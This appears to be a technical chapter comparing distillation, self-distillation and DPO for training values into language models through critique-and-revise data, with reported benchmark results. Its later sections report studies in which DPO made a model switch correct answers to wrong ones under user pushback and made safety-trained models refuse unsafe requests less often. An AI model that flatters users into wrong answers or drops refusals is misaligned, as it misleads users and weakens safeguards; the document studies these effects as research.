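Informative targets help a student only as far as it learns to match them. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained students to imitate a group of five image classifiers on CIFAR-100. On new images, the best student's top prediction matched the teacher's 86% of the time. Students of an entirely different teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as much, so a good part of the agreement came from both networks being right. In a simpler test, a small network trained to copy a teacher of identical design agreed with it on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

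The exception was a student that started close to the teacher's final weights. When Stanton and colleagues mixed those weights with random ones, a 37.5% share of the teacher's weights was enough for the student to agree with the teacher almost completely, but 25% was not. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. This favours self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. It is less clear whether this applies to Constitutional AI, because its student started from a pretrained model and not from the reviser.

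Students that matched their teacher more closely were not always more accurate. But when the teacher was a group of networks, the student that matched it best was always the best calibrated. Poor matching is therefore a particular problem when the goal is to pass on the teacher's uncertainty.

### Making soft targets from a finished text

A language model's probabilities depend on its prompt, so a model can act as its own teacher. The teacher copy gets extra material in its prompt that the student copy lacks, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The methods differ in what the extra material is, which text they compare the two copies on, and the direction of the KL divergence.

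The direction matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Forward KL, or KL(teacher‖student), penalises a student for giving too little probability to answers the teacher rates as likely, whereas reverse KL, or KL(student‖teacher), mainly penalises it for producing answers the teacher rates as unlikely. If the teacher has the reviser's probabilities from the novel example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student has narrowed to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the forward KL is 0.96 and the reverse KL is only 0.42. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, but a student that doesn't match exactly is more likely to keep the minority answers if it was trained with forward KL.

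**Context distillation** is the oldest of these methods, and researchers applied it to values from the start. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues used a prompt designed to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. They then trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

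Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is the text that follows, and $p_0$ is the original model. This is forward KL, which weights each text by how likely the prompted model is to write it. Contractors who talked with the models noticed a small decline compared with using the prompt.

Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the method to abstract instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). So a written principle or a critique could serve as the context, if someone has kept it. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024), which proposes a rival method, argues that the student can do no better than the prompted model and that its answers may become less varied.

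**Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)** needs only a question and a demonstrated answer, so a revised answer would work as the demonstration. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). The student receives the question and writes its own answer. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, also has the demonstration in its prompt. It assigns next-token probabilities at each point in the student's answer. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the objective as reverse KL. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that SDFT treats the teacher's distribution as the complete solution at every token, though it could be used only as a hint about which way to move the student.

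**Feedback-conditioned self-distillation** has the same structure but can use feedback in place of a demonstration. Its best-known version is SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues. In a coding task, the teacher's prompt might include an error message or a failed test. It can also include a correct solution, as Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, explain. The teacher writes nothing new and only re-scores the student's tokens, a point that *MulFeRL* (2026) also makes. *DemoPSD* (2026) writes the loss as reverse KL, which gives each token $y_t$ of the student's answer the signal

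$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

We can treat each whole answer in the novel example as one token. If the student gives praise a probability of 0.85 and the teacher, with a critique in its prompt, gives it 0.3, a draft that praises the plan gets a signal of $\ln(0.3/0.85) \approx -1.04$, and training makes praise less likely. SDPO suits the critique-and-revise loop well, but the student has to write the draft, and SDPO's feedback form needs the critique.

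**Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD)** keeps the format of supervised fine-tuning. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) put the demonstrated answer in the teacher's prompt and tell the teacher to repeat it. They then use forward KL to compare the teacher's and student's predictions at each token of that answer. Neither copy of the model has to generate text during training.

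| Method | Extra material for the teacher | Text scored | KL direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | A general prompt | Text as the prompted model would write it | Forward |
| SDFT | The demonstrated answer | The student's own answer | Reverse |
| SDPO | Feedback or a correct solution | The student's own answer | Reverse |
| GCD | The demonstrated answer | The demonstrated answer | Forward |

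These are the standard forms. Baumann and colleagues, following SDPO, use a blend of the two KL directions in their experiments.

### What Gold-Conditioned Distillation achieves

GCD is the closest substitute for SFT on revised answers because it uses the same data and changes only the target. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on tool use, chemistry, biology, and a mixture of physics and materials science, one task at a time. The table shows average accuracy on held-out questions.

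| Model | Before training | SFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.57 | 68.91 | 70.66 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.86 | 71.86 | 73.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.03 | 70.49 | 71.11 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 58.51 | 71.15 | 72.59 |

The gains are consistent but small, and much of the improvement comes from tool use, where GCD beat SFT by 1 to 8 points. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so a five-point gap is about five questions. Repeated runs with different random seeds gave similar gaps on the two smaller Qwen models, but those runs used the same 97 questions. On science questions, GCD did better than SFT in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six.

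In a second experiment, three of the models were trained on news from after their training cutoff, about which they had almost no prior knowledge. GCD scored higher than SFT on two models (38.00 to 36.75 and 38.75 to 35.50) and lower on Llama (45.75 to 48.25).

Zhu and colleagues also examined the soft targets, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on tool use. They selected positions where the teacher gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.85 or less even with the answer in its prompt. Typical alternatives at these positions were "mass" for "weight" and "get" for "create".

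| At low-confidence positions | Before training | SFT | GCD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demonstrated token | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Probability of the teacher's top alternatives | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

SFT left almost no probability on the alternatives. GCD left more than twice as much, but it still ended far from the teacher's original distribution, partly because the teacher is a moving average of the student, so its distribution narrowed as the student's did.

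Two comparisons suggest that the content of these targets matters as well as their softness. Uniform label smoothing raised tool-use accuracy by at most about three points over SFT, and some settings lowered it, while GCD raised it by more than five. This fits Müller and colleagues' finding that evenly spread probability contains no information about the alternatives. The second comparison added a KL divergence penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model. On the news task, a weak penalty changed little and stronger ones left the model well below plain SFT. The direction of the KL divergence mattered even more, as news accuracy fell from 38 to 11 when Zhu and colleagues switched GCD to reverse KL.

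GCD did little to preserve older abilities. SFT on tool use lowered the models' average score on five general benchmarks by two to five points, and GCD recovered less than one point of this on every model. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the training tasks was about values.

One of the general benchmarks, TruthfulQA, comes close to measuring values because it tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, news training cut the score from 58.6 to 36.8 with SFT and to 36.5 with GCD, so GCD's soft targets gave no protection. The score fell only to 53.9 with SDFT, but SDFT had hardly learned the news. Tool use is a fairer comparison because SDFT learned that task on all three Qwen models. SDFT left their TruthfulQA scores at or slightly above the starting level, while SFT and GCD lowered them. This suggests that training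 on the model's own text protects existing behaviour better than using soft targets on text from another source.

Whether training on a model's own text also teaches new behaviour seems to depend on what the model already knows. On the news task, SDFT reached at most about 10%, even though Zhu and colleagues tried several learning rates and switched it to forward KL because of a known issue in the released code. They attribute this to the student's early answers, which are mostly wrong and give the teacher little useful material. Mathematics shows the opposite pattern. In *Learning What to Distill* (Liang, Zhang and Gao, 2026), SFT on worked solutions lowered Qwen3-4B's average on three competition tests from 60.9 to 46.7, while self-distillation on the model's own attempts raised it slightly, to 61.5. Pretrained models already know a good deal about candour and harm, so teaching common values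 may be more like the mathematics case than the news case, though unfamiliar norms could be different.

### Whose uncertainty is in the rebuilt targets?

A GCD teacher computes soft targets from the question, the revised answer and its own parameters. If a confident reviser and a hesitant one both choose A for the same question, the targets are identical. They may be useful, but by the data-processing inequality they can't contain more information about the reviser than the answer did.

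What they add comes from the model that acts as teacher. In the measurements by Zhu and colleagues, the demonstrated token had an average probability of 0.10 before training and 0.55 once the answer was in the prompt. Those happen to be the averages one would get from a teacher that copies the answer half the time and otherwise follows the model's old habits. Apply that rule to the novel example, where the model starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05:

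| | A (names the risk) | B (praises the plan) | C (asks about savings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviser | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rebuilt soft target | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.025 |

The reviser preferred B to C by three to one, but in the rebuilt target B is seventeen times as likely as C. B is also what the model wrote in its draft. GCD preserves what the model was already inclined to write, which is harmless when the choice is between "weight" and "mass". In values training, that inclination is often the fault the revision was meant to remove, and a student that matched this target exactly would still praise the plan 42.5% of the time. A real teacher with a candid answer in its prompt may lower the probability of praise more than this simple mixture does, but Zhu and colleagues did not test value questions.

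The averages also leave out the many positions where the teacher was nearly certain. A teacher instructed to repeat an answer can give a token a probability of 0.99 because it is copying, even if the reviser chose that token by a narrow margin.

Developers who still have the reviser, the draft and the critique can recover the reviser's token probabilities by running it over the revised answer again. Saving the most likely tokens and their probabilities when the reviser first writes the answer would be simpler. Those numbers would still need interpretation, because much of a model's uncertainty is about wording. The first few words may determine whether the answer is candid or gives praise, and in a candid answer the later probabilities only describe how to finish it.

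### Teachers that know the answer express less doubt

The effect of knowing the answer is easy to measure when a teacher writes out its reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 hard mathematics problems and counted ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". The model used an average of 182.5 of these words per response without help, and 8.8 when its prompt included the full solution with the original reasoning. The responses were also much shorter with the solution, but the rate of these words still fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

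Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by ordinary SFT on 800 correct responses, written either unaided or with the solution in view. Training on the unaided responses left its scores roughly unchanged. Training on the responses written with the solution in view cut its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 54.8 to 20.2. Every training answer was correct, so the damage came from how the model had reached and presented the answers. A student that imitates responses written with the solution in view learns to proceed as if it had information that it won't have when it is used.

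Length could explain part of this, since the aided responses were about a sixth as long. Two further experiments suggest that removing expressions of doubt also contributes. Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during reinforcement learning and saw a similar but smaller decline. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), the model was not given a solution, only told to proceed without expressing doubt. Fine-tuning on 800 of its correct responses still lowered its reasoning performance.

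Soft targets did not prevent the problem. Under SDPO with full solutions, the same 7-billion-parameter model lost about 40% on AIME 2024 and about 15% on an easier competition. Updating the teacher along with the student made the problem worse, because the teacher became more confident as the student did.

The effect depends on how much of the solution the teacher is given. When Kim and colleagues removed the original reasoning from the solution and left only the final write-up, the model used 159.8 doubt words, almost as many as without help. In *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher the final answer plus anywhere from none to all of the reasoning. The more reasoning the teacher had, the further its predictions moved from the student's. A student with 1.7 billion parameters learned most when the teacher had half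 the reasoning, and on hard problems the best teacher had none of it. A revised answer without its critique resembles a solution with some or all of its reasoning removed, so showing it to the teacher may suppress less doubt than the mathematics results first suggest.

But the reviser has the draft and a list of its faults, which the student does not have. A revised answer may therefore sound more certain than the question warrants, as the aided solutions did. This is an inference from mathematics, where a model can use doubt to catch mistakes halfway through a long calculation. It has less opportunity to do so in a short reply about quitting a job.

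Suppressing doubt does not always hurt. SDPO improved results in chemistry while shortening the answers, and Kim and colleagues point out that the training and test questions came from the same six types. To check this, they varied the number of mathematics problems used for training. SDPO quickly reached high training scores with short, confident answers when it trained on up to 128 problems, but it began to fall behind ordinary reinforcement learning at 512. On unfamiliar competition problems, SDPO did worst when it had trained on the fewest problems. If values behave the same way, confident revised answers would look fine on prompts like those in the training set, and the harm would appear in unfamiliar situations.

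### Separating the correction from the teacher's habits

A teacher also passes on preferences unrelated to the feedback in its prompt. Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give phrasing and formatting as examples in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*. They compute the teacher's probabilities with and without the feedback, and train the student only on the difference. If the feedback doesn't change the teacher's probabilities at a token, the target there equals the student's own distribution.

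Moeini and colleagues measure each change in a token's probability relative to how far that probability could have moved. Suppose feedback raises a correct token from 0.95 to 0.98 and a wrong one from 0.01 to 0.012. The wrong token grew by 20% and the correct one by 3%, so the ratio of probabilities favours the wrong token. On their measure, the correct token covered 60% of its remaining distance to 1 and the wrong token 0.2%. Their method outperformed SDPO on trivia, science, tool-use and simulated household tasks.

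This isolates the effect of the feedback but doesn't check whether the feedback was right. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* that standard self-distillation treats everything in the feedback as infallible, although a teacher that follows it may still be wrong. They remove one part of the feedback at a time and measure how much the update changes. When the whole update is too large, they reduce the influence of the parts that contribute most to it. This limits how far bad feedback can move the model, but it may also weaken correct feedback.

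Baumann and colleagues use a second teacher in place of a second pass without feedback. One teacher has a correct solution in its prompt and the other an incorrect one. Both become brief and confident, so subtracting one signal from the other largely cancels that shared habit:

$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{p_{+}(y_t)}{p_{-}(y_t)}$$

Here $p_+$ is the probability that the teacher with the correct solution gives to the student's token, and $p_-$ is the probability that the teacher with the incorrect solution gives to it. On mathematics problems, training towards the correct-solution teacher alone raised training accuracy but not test accuracy, and answers became shorter. With the contrast between the two teachers, training and test accuracy both rose steadily, and answers grew longer only gradually. In values training, the revised answer and the rejected draft could replace the correct and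 incorrect solutions, although a draft is not always as clearly wrong as a failed calculation.

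## What does the rejected draft add?

Contrasting a correct-solution teacher with an incorrect-solution teacher works because it cancels the habits they share. A preference pair does something similar without a teacher. Developers keep the draft, label the revised answer as the better one, and train on both. In some experiments, text that damages a model when used alone improves it when paired with worse text. In others, the pairs make a model more likely to do what the preferred answers avoid.

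### How DPO uses a pair

Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between two answers' rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this fact to do without a separate reward model. They began with the usual goal of reinforcement learning from preferences, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

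$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The reference is normally the model as it stood after SFT, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for leaving it. The model that best meets this goal has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over all possible answers, which makes it impractical to compute. Solving for the reward gives

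$$r(x, y) = \beta \, \big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Because $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and obtained the DPO loss. With the prompt omitted from the notation, the loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ is

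$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is called the implicit reward. It starts at zero for every answer and becomes positive for answers that training has made more likely. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_r) - \hat r(y_c)\big) \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r)\big]$$

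The bracketed term is the SFT gradient for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one. The factor in front is a weight that starts at half of $\beta$, grows if the model ranks the pair wrongly, and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

### What cancels between draft and revision

In the example of the user who wants to quit a job and write a novel, the draft (B) is empty praise and the revised answer (A) names the risk. SFT on A lowers the logits of both B and C, the sensible question about savings. For the pair of A and B, the bracketed difference is $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B. It is 0 for C, which was not rejected, so C keeps its logit.

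Under DPO, the initial push against B is also the same no matter how often the model writes B, whereas under SFT it weakens as B becomes less likely. This difference matters when one model writes the drafts and another learns from the revisions, as in Constitutional AI.

The log-probability of a longer answer is a sum over its tokens. If the draft and the revision begin with the same words, the terms for those words are equal and cancel exactly in the subtraction. Words they share later cancel only approximately, because the text before them differs. So if a short, evasive draft is revised into a short, candid answer, training on the difference mostly reinforces candour and has little effect on brevity. SFT on the revision would reinforce both.

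The subtraction also removes information about how likely A and B are in absolute terms, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, compared with the same ratio in the reference model. For example, a model with probabilities of 0.94, 0.047 and 0.013 for A, B and C has a ratio of 20 to 1, and so does one with 0.02, 0.001 and 0.979. Their DPO loss is identical, although the second model gives the revised answer only 2% of the time.

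DPO also has no natural end point if a pair always has the same label, because the loss keeps falling as the ratio grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the factor $\sigma$ in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only after the ratio has grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. SFT on sampled answers, by contrast, settles when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

### A direction without a stopping point

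Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested how much a model can learn from just the difference between preferred and rejected answers. They took UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and removed every response from models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, so even the preferred answers came from models weaker than the ones being trained. They then compared SFT on the preferred answers with DPO on the pairs, using the average score on eight benchmarks.

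| Model | Before training | SFT on preferred answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models' answers more like the weaker text. DPO improved both models with the same text because the preferred answers were still better than the rejected ones. The larger model gained only 0.6 points from DPO, so the more striking result is that DPO avoided the 7.8-point loss from SFT.

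A second experiment used an easily counted quality, the number of sections with bold headings. Before training, the 3B model wrote 5.9 such sections per answer.

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with three sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with two sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
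| DPO, three sections preferred to three | 6.1 |

Pairing the rejected draft with the final answer shows the model which direction the person preferred. A model that sees only three-section answers cannot learn whether the person who chose them wanted more sections or fewer. But the pair doesn't show how far to go in that direction, which the final answer does. No answer in the data had more than three sections, yet after DPO the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

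Revisions about values could cause the same problem. Suppose a draft contains no warning and the revised answer contains one. SFT teaches the model to give one warning, while DPO teaches it that more warnings are better. If the reviser thought one warning was exactly right, the revised answer reflects that but its comparison with the draft does not.

Geng and colleagues also tested preferred answers that were no better than the model's own. They used DPO to train the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the reversed run shows that it didn't come from DPO training in general.

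They explain the effect with a simple classifier. Each model is a direction $\theta$ in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction $\theta^*$. Training a student to prefer the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$ moves the student, on average, in proportion to

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

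Errors that both teachers share cancel in this difference. The better teacher lies closer to $\theta^*$, so the difference points partly towards $\theta^*$ even if both teachers are worse than the student. The remaining errors are nearly at right angles to the student's errors and do little harm at first. Geng and colleagues calculate that if the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs would help the student once the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

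The same classifier shows why training has to stop. If all the errors are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy rises from 80% to about 80.2%, then falls as the teachers' errors build up. With unlimited training, it ends at 57%, below both teachers. Geng and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in the length of training. DPO's shrinking weight slows this drift but, as the 81 headings show, may not stop it in time.

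### How well the result holds up

On a larger scale, Geng and colleagues post-trained an 8B model from Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. They paired answers from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen 2.5 models and always labeled the 3B model's answer as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the 8B model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training instead on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which used much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0.

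They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the quality gap between the two answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings made the student model worse. In both, answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen were preferred, and the rejected answers came from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. All of these answers were probably much better than the student's own, and DPO made both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely. A rejected draft is therefore less useful, and possibly harmful, if it is better than what the student would write.

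Developers of open models have since adopted the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that more SFT on reasoning written by the model Qwen3 32B "outright hurts" performance, but that pairing the same text with much worse text made it useful again. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing those pairs for DPO, which at first left the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. DPO helped only after the developers switched off a mechanism that balances work between parts of the network.

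Other results suggest that models learn a limited amount from preference pairs that all differ in the same systematic way. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares pairs built from two models with a mixed preference dataset. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the mixed data raised the benchmark average by 3.18 points, while five datasets, each built from a single pair of models, raised it by an average of 0.55. Having one reviser correct one model's drafts is closer to the two-model setup, though a varied list of principles would add different kinds of contrast.

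A model may also learn from a difference between the two answers other than the one the label was meant to mark. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of worked mathematics solutions. They tried all four combinations of right and wrong solutions, including pairs in which a wrong solution was preferred to a right one. Accuracy rose from about 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, so even the reversed pairs helped. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. They had no run with random labels, so some of the gain could also be a general effect of DPO on this model. Either way, labelling the revised answer as less harmful doesn't guarantee that the model learns harmlessness from it.

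### Pairing a draft with its minimal revision

The experiments so far mostly compared answers that different models wrote independently. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead built pairs from drafts and revisions in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. In their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), the model in training writes a draft and a stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible. Independent answers to the same question can differ in many irrelevant ways, such as length, layout and choice of examples, and a minimal revision avoids most of those differences.

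D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct draft answers to 32,000 prompts and GPT-4-turbo revise them for clarity, correctness and engagement. They compared these pairs with three other datasets built on the same prompts. Two of those datasets paired finished answers, with the better one chosen by GPT-4-turbo or according to an existing rating. In the third, GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer without seeing the draft, and the new answer always counted as better. The table shows Llama's gain on the August 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 40.5%, and each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints.

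| Source of the preferred answer | SFT on the preferred answer alone | DPO on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal revision of the draft (CLAIR) | +2.70 | +5.05 |
| Better of the model's own two answers | +4.20 | +5.20 |
| Better of two other models' answers | +2.85 | +4.30 |
| New answer from GPT-4-turbo | +5.05 | −3.10 |

The revisions were the least useful of the four for SFT, but nearly the most useful as part of a pair. The new answers from GPT-4-turbo were the best for SFT and the worst as part of a pair. A minimal revision keeps much of the weaker model's draft, including faults the reviser left alone, so a model learns less from imitating it than from imitating a new answer. When the model can compare the revision with the draft, having few changes is an advantage. Discarding the draft therefore loses more when the final answer is a revision than when it was written from scratch.

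These differences are a few points on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and choosing the best checkpoint inflates them all. On the June 2024 version of the test, DPO on the CLAIR pairs gained only 0.55 points. The June figures for SFT on the revisions are identical to those for another dataset, probably because of a copying error, so only the August comparison between SFT and DPO is usable.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute some of DPO's weakness to what a pair leaves out. Suppose the preferred answers deserve 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6. A model that already writes answers worth 9 would get worse by imitating either, but the label only shows that one answer is better than the other. Their remedy, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), makes developers choose between two losses:

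$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(y_r)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected answer more, which suits a model that is already better than its data. On the August test, APO-zero with CLAIR pairs gained 5.95 points, more than any other combination, while APO-down with the same pairs lost 1.20. On the June test, APO-zero gained 7.65.

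A critique-and-revise pipeline often supplies the information needed to choose an APO variant. If the model in training wrote the draft, the draft shows how well the model currently performs. A successful revision is better than that, so APO-zero is the natural choice. If a different model wrote the drafts, developers have to check separately whether the revisions are better than what the model in training already produces.

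### Matched comparisons of SFT and DPO

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of the two objectives. The researchers trained legal judge models, which score other models' answers, to prefer answers supported by the retrieved documents, and to prefer a refusal when the documents are insufficient. They trained one copy of Ministral-8B with DPO on 2,540 pairs and another with SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs, using the same learning rate and number of passes. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

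| Test | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (373 pairs) | 56.8 | 60.3 (+3.5) | 72.7 (+15.9) |
| Legal questions (156 pairs) | 56.4 | 58.3 (+1.9) | 91.7 (+35.3) |

The test favours DPO because a model passes if it gives the better answer a higher log-probability than the worse one, and DPO trains models to increase almost exactly this difference. Franzone and colleagues point this out, and they did not test whether the trained models write better answers.

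Some of the 35-point gain may have come from the trained model learning to recognise the style of machine-rewritten text. Refusals in the original legal data were much shorter than answers, so the researchers had a model lengthen the short texts, using the same few prompts for the training and test sets. Training on the original legal pairs improved Ministral-8B by 2.6 points on the rewritten test questions, while training on the rewritten pairs improved it by 22.5. Balancing the lengths probably helped too. The 12-point advantage over SFT on the general questions is more convincing.

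Results are more mixed in tests of what models write. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained a small Qwen model on questions it already answered correctly in every attempt. A judge or an automatic score ranked the correct answers by quality. SFT trained the model to imitate correct answers, while DPO trained it to prefer the best answer to the worst. On long sums, accuracy rose from 10.6% to 19.4% with SFT, but only to 14.0–16.3% with DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, SFT barely changed the starting score of 67.8%. DPO reached 75.5% when a stronger model ranked the answers, 69.3% when the model ranked its own, and 67.7% when the ranking was random.

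So a model can learn much more from a preferred answer paired with a rejected one than from the preferred answer alone, but only if the ranking is reliable. On GSM8K, the small model's own rankings tended slightly to contradict the stronger judge's. A critique-and-revise pipeline ranks each revision above its draft, which assumes that every revision is an improvement.

### Differences that nobody meant to teach

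DPO can reinforce any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, intended or not. In Zhang's small replication of Constitutional AI, many revised answers ended in strings of emojis. If the drafts had ended the same way, the emojis would have had little effect on DPO training. If they appeared only in the revisions, DPO might have amplified them as it amplified the bold headings.

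A difference can also be invisible in every individual pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied what happens when a user objects to a model's correct answer to a factual question. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet only 4% of the training pairs contained more than one turn, and the researchers found no example of a model giving in to a mistaken user.

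Most of the increase came from pairs in which Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A student trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and one trained on them with the labels reversed gave in 0.6% of the time. Across 15 pairings of models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the student's rate. SFT on the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that use both preferred and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

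Filtering the data hardly helped unless it removed a large share of the pairs, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the whole set. A critique-and-revise pipeline has the same weakness if a strong model revises a weaker model's drafts, as in CLAIR. Constitutional AI used the same model to draft and revise, so most of the model's general habits would appear in both texts and cancel, except those that the revision prompts bring out.

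### When draft and revision are too much alike

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that pairs with almost no differences are also risky, even though they leave little room for unintended ones. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answer along with that of the rejected one, which they call likelihood displacement. The loss still falls as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. The lost probability must go to other answers, as it went to C in the model that almost never gave the revised answer.

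They showed this with one-word answers. They asked models to agree or disagree with a statement and trained them on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of that probability shifted to "Yes".

The reason is easiest to see with invented numbers. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and gives each token a logit according to how well the token's own list matches it. Suppose the lists have two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic. "Never" is (1, 1), "No" is (1, 0.2) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference:

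$$(1,\ 0.2) - (1,\ 1) = (0,\ -0.8)$$

For each unit of movement, the logit of "Never" falls by 0.8 and that of "No" by 0.16, while that of "Yes" stays the same, so "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. The subtraction has removed the negative meaning that "Never" and "No" share, and nothing else in the loss preserves it.

In the same way, training a model to refuse can make it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request, and used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After training, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

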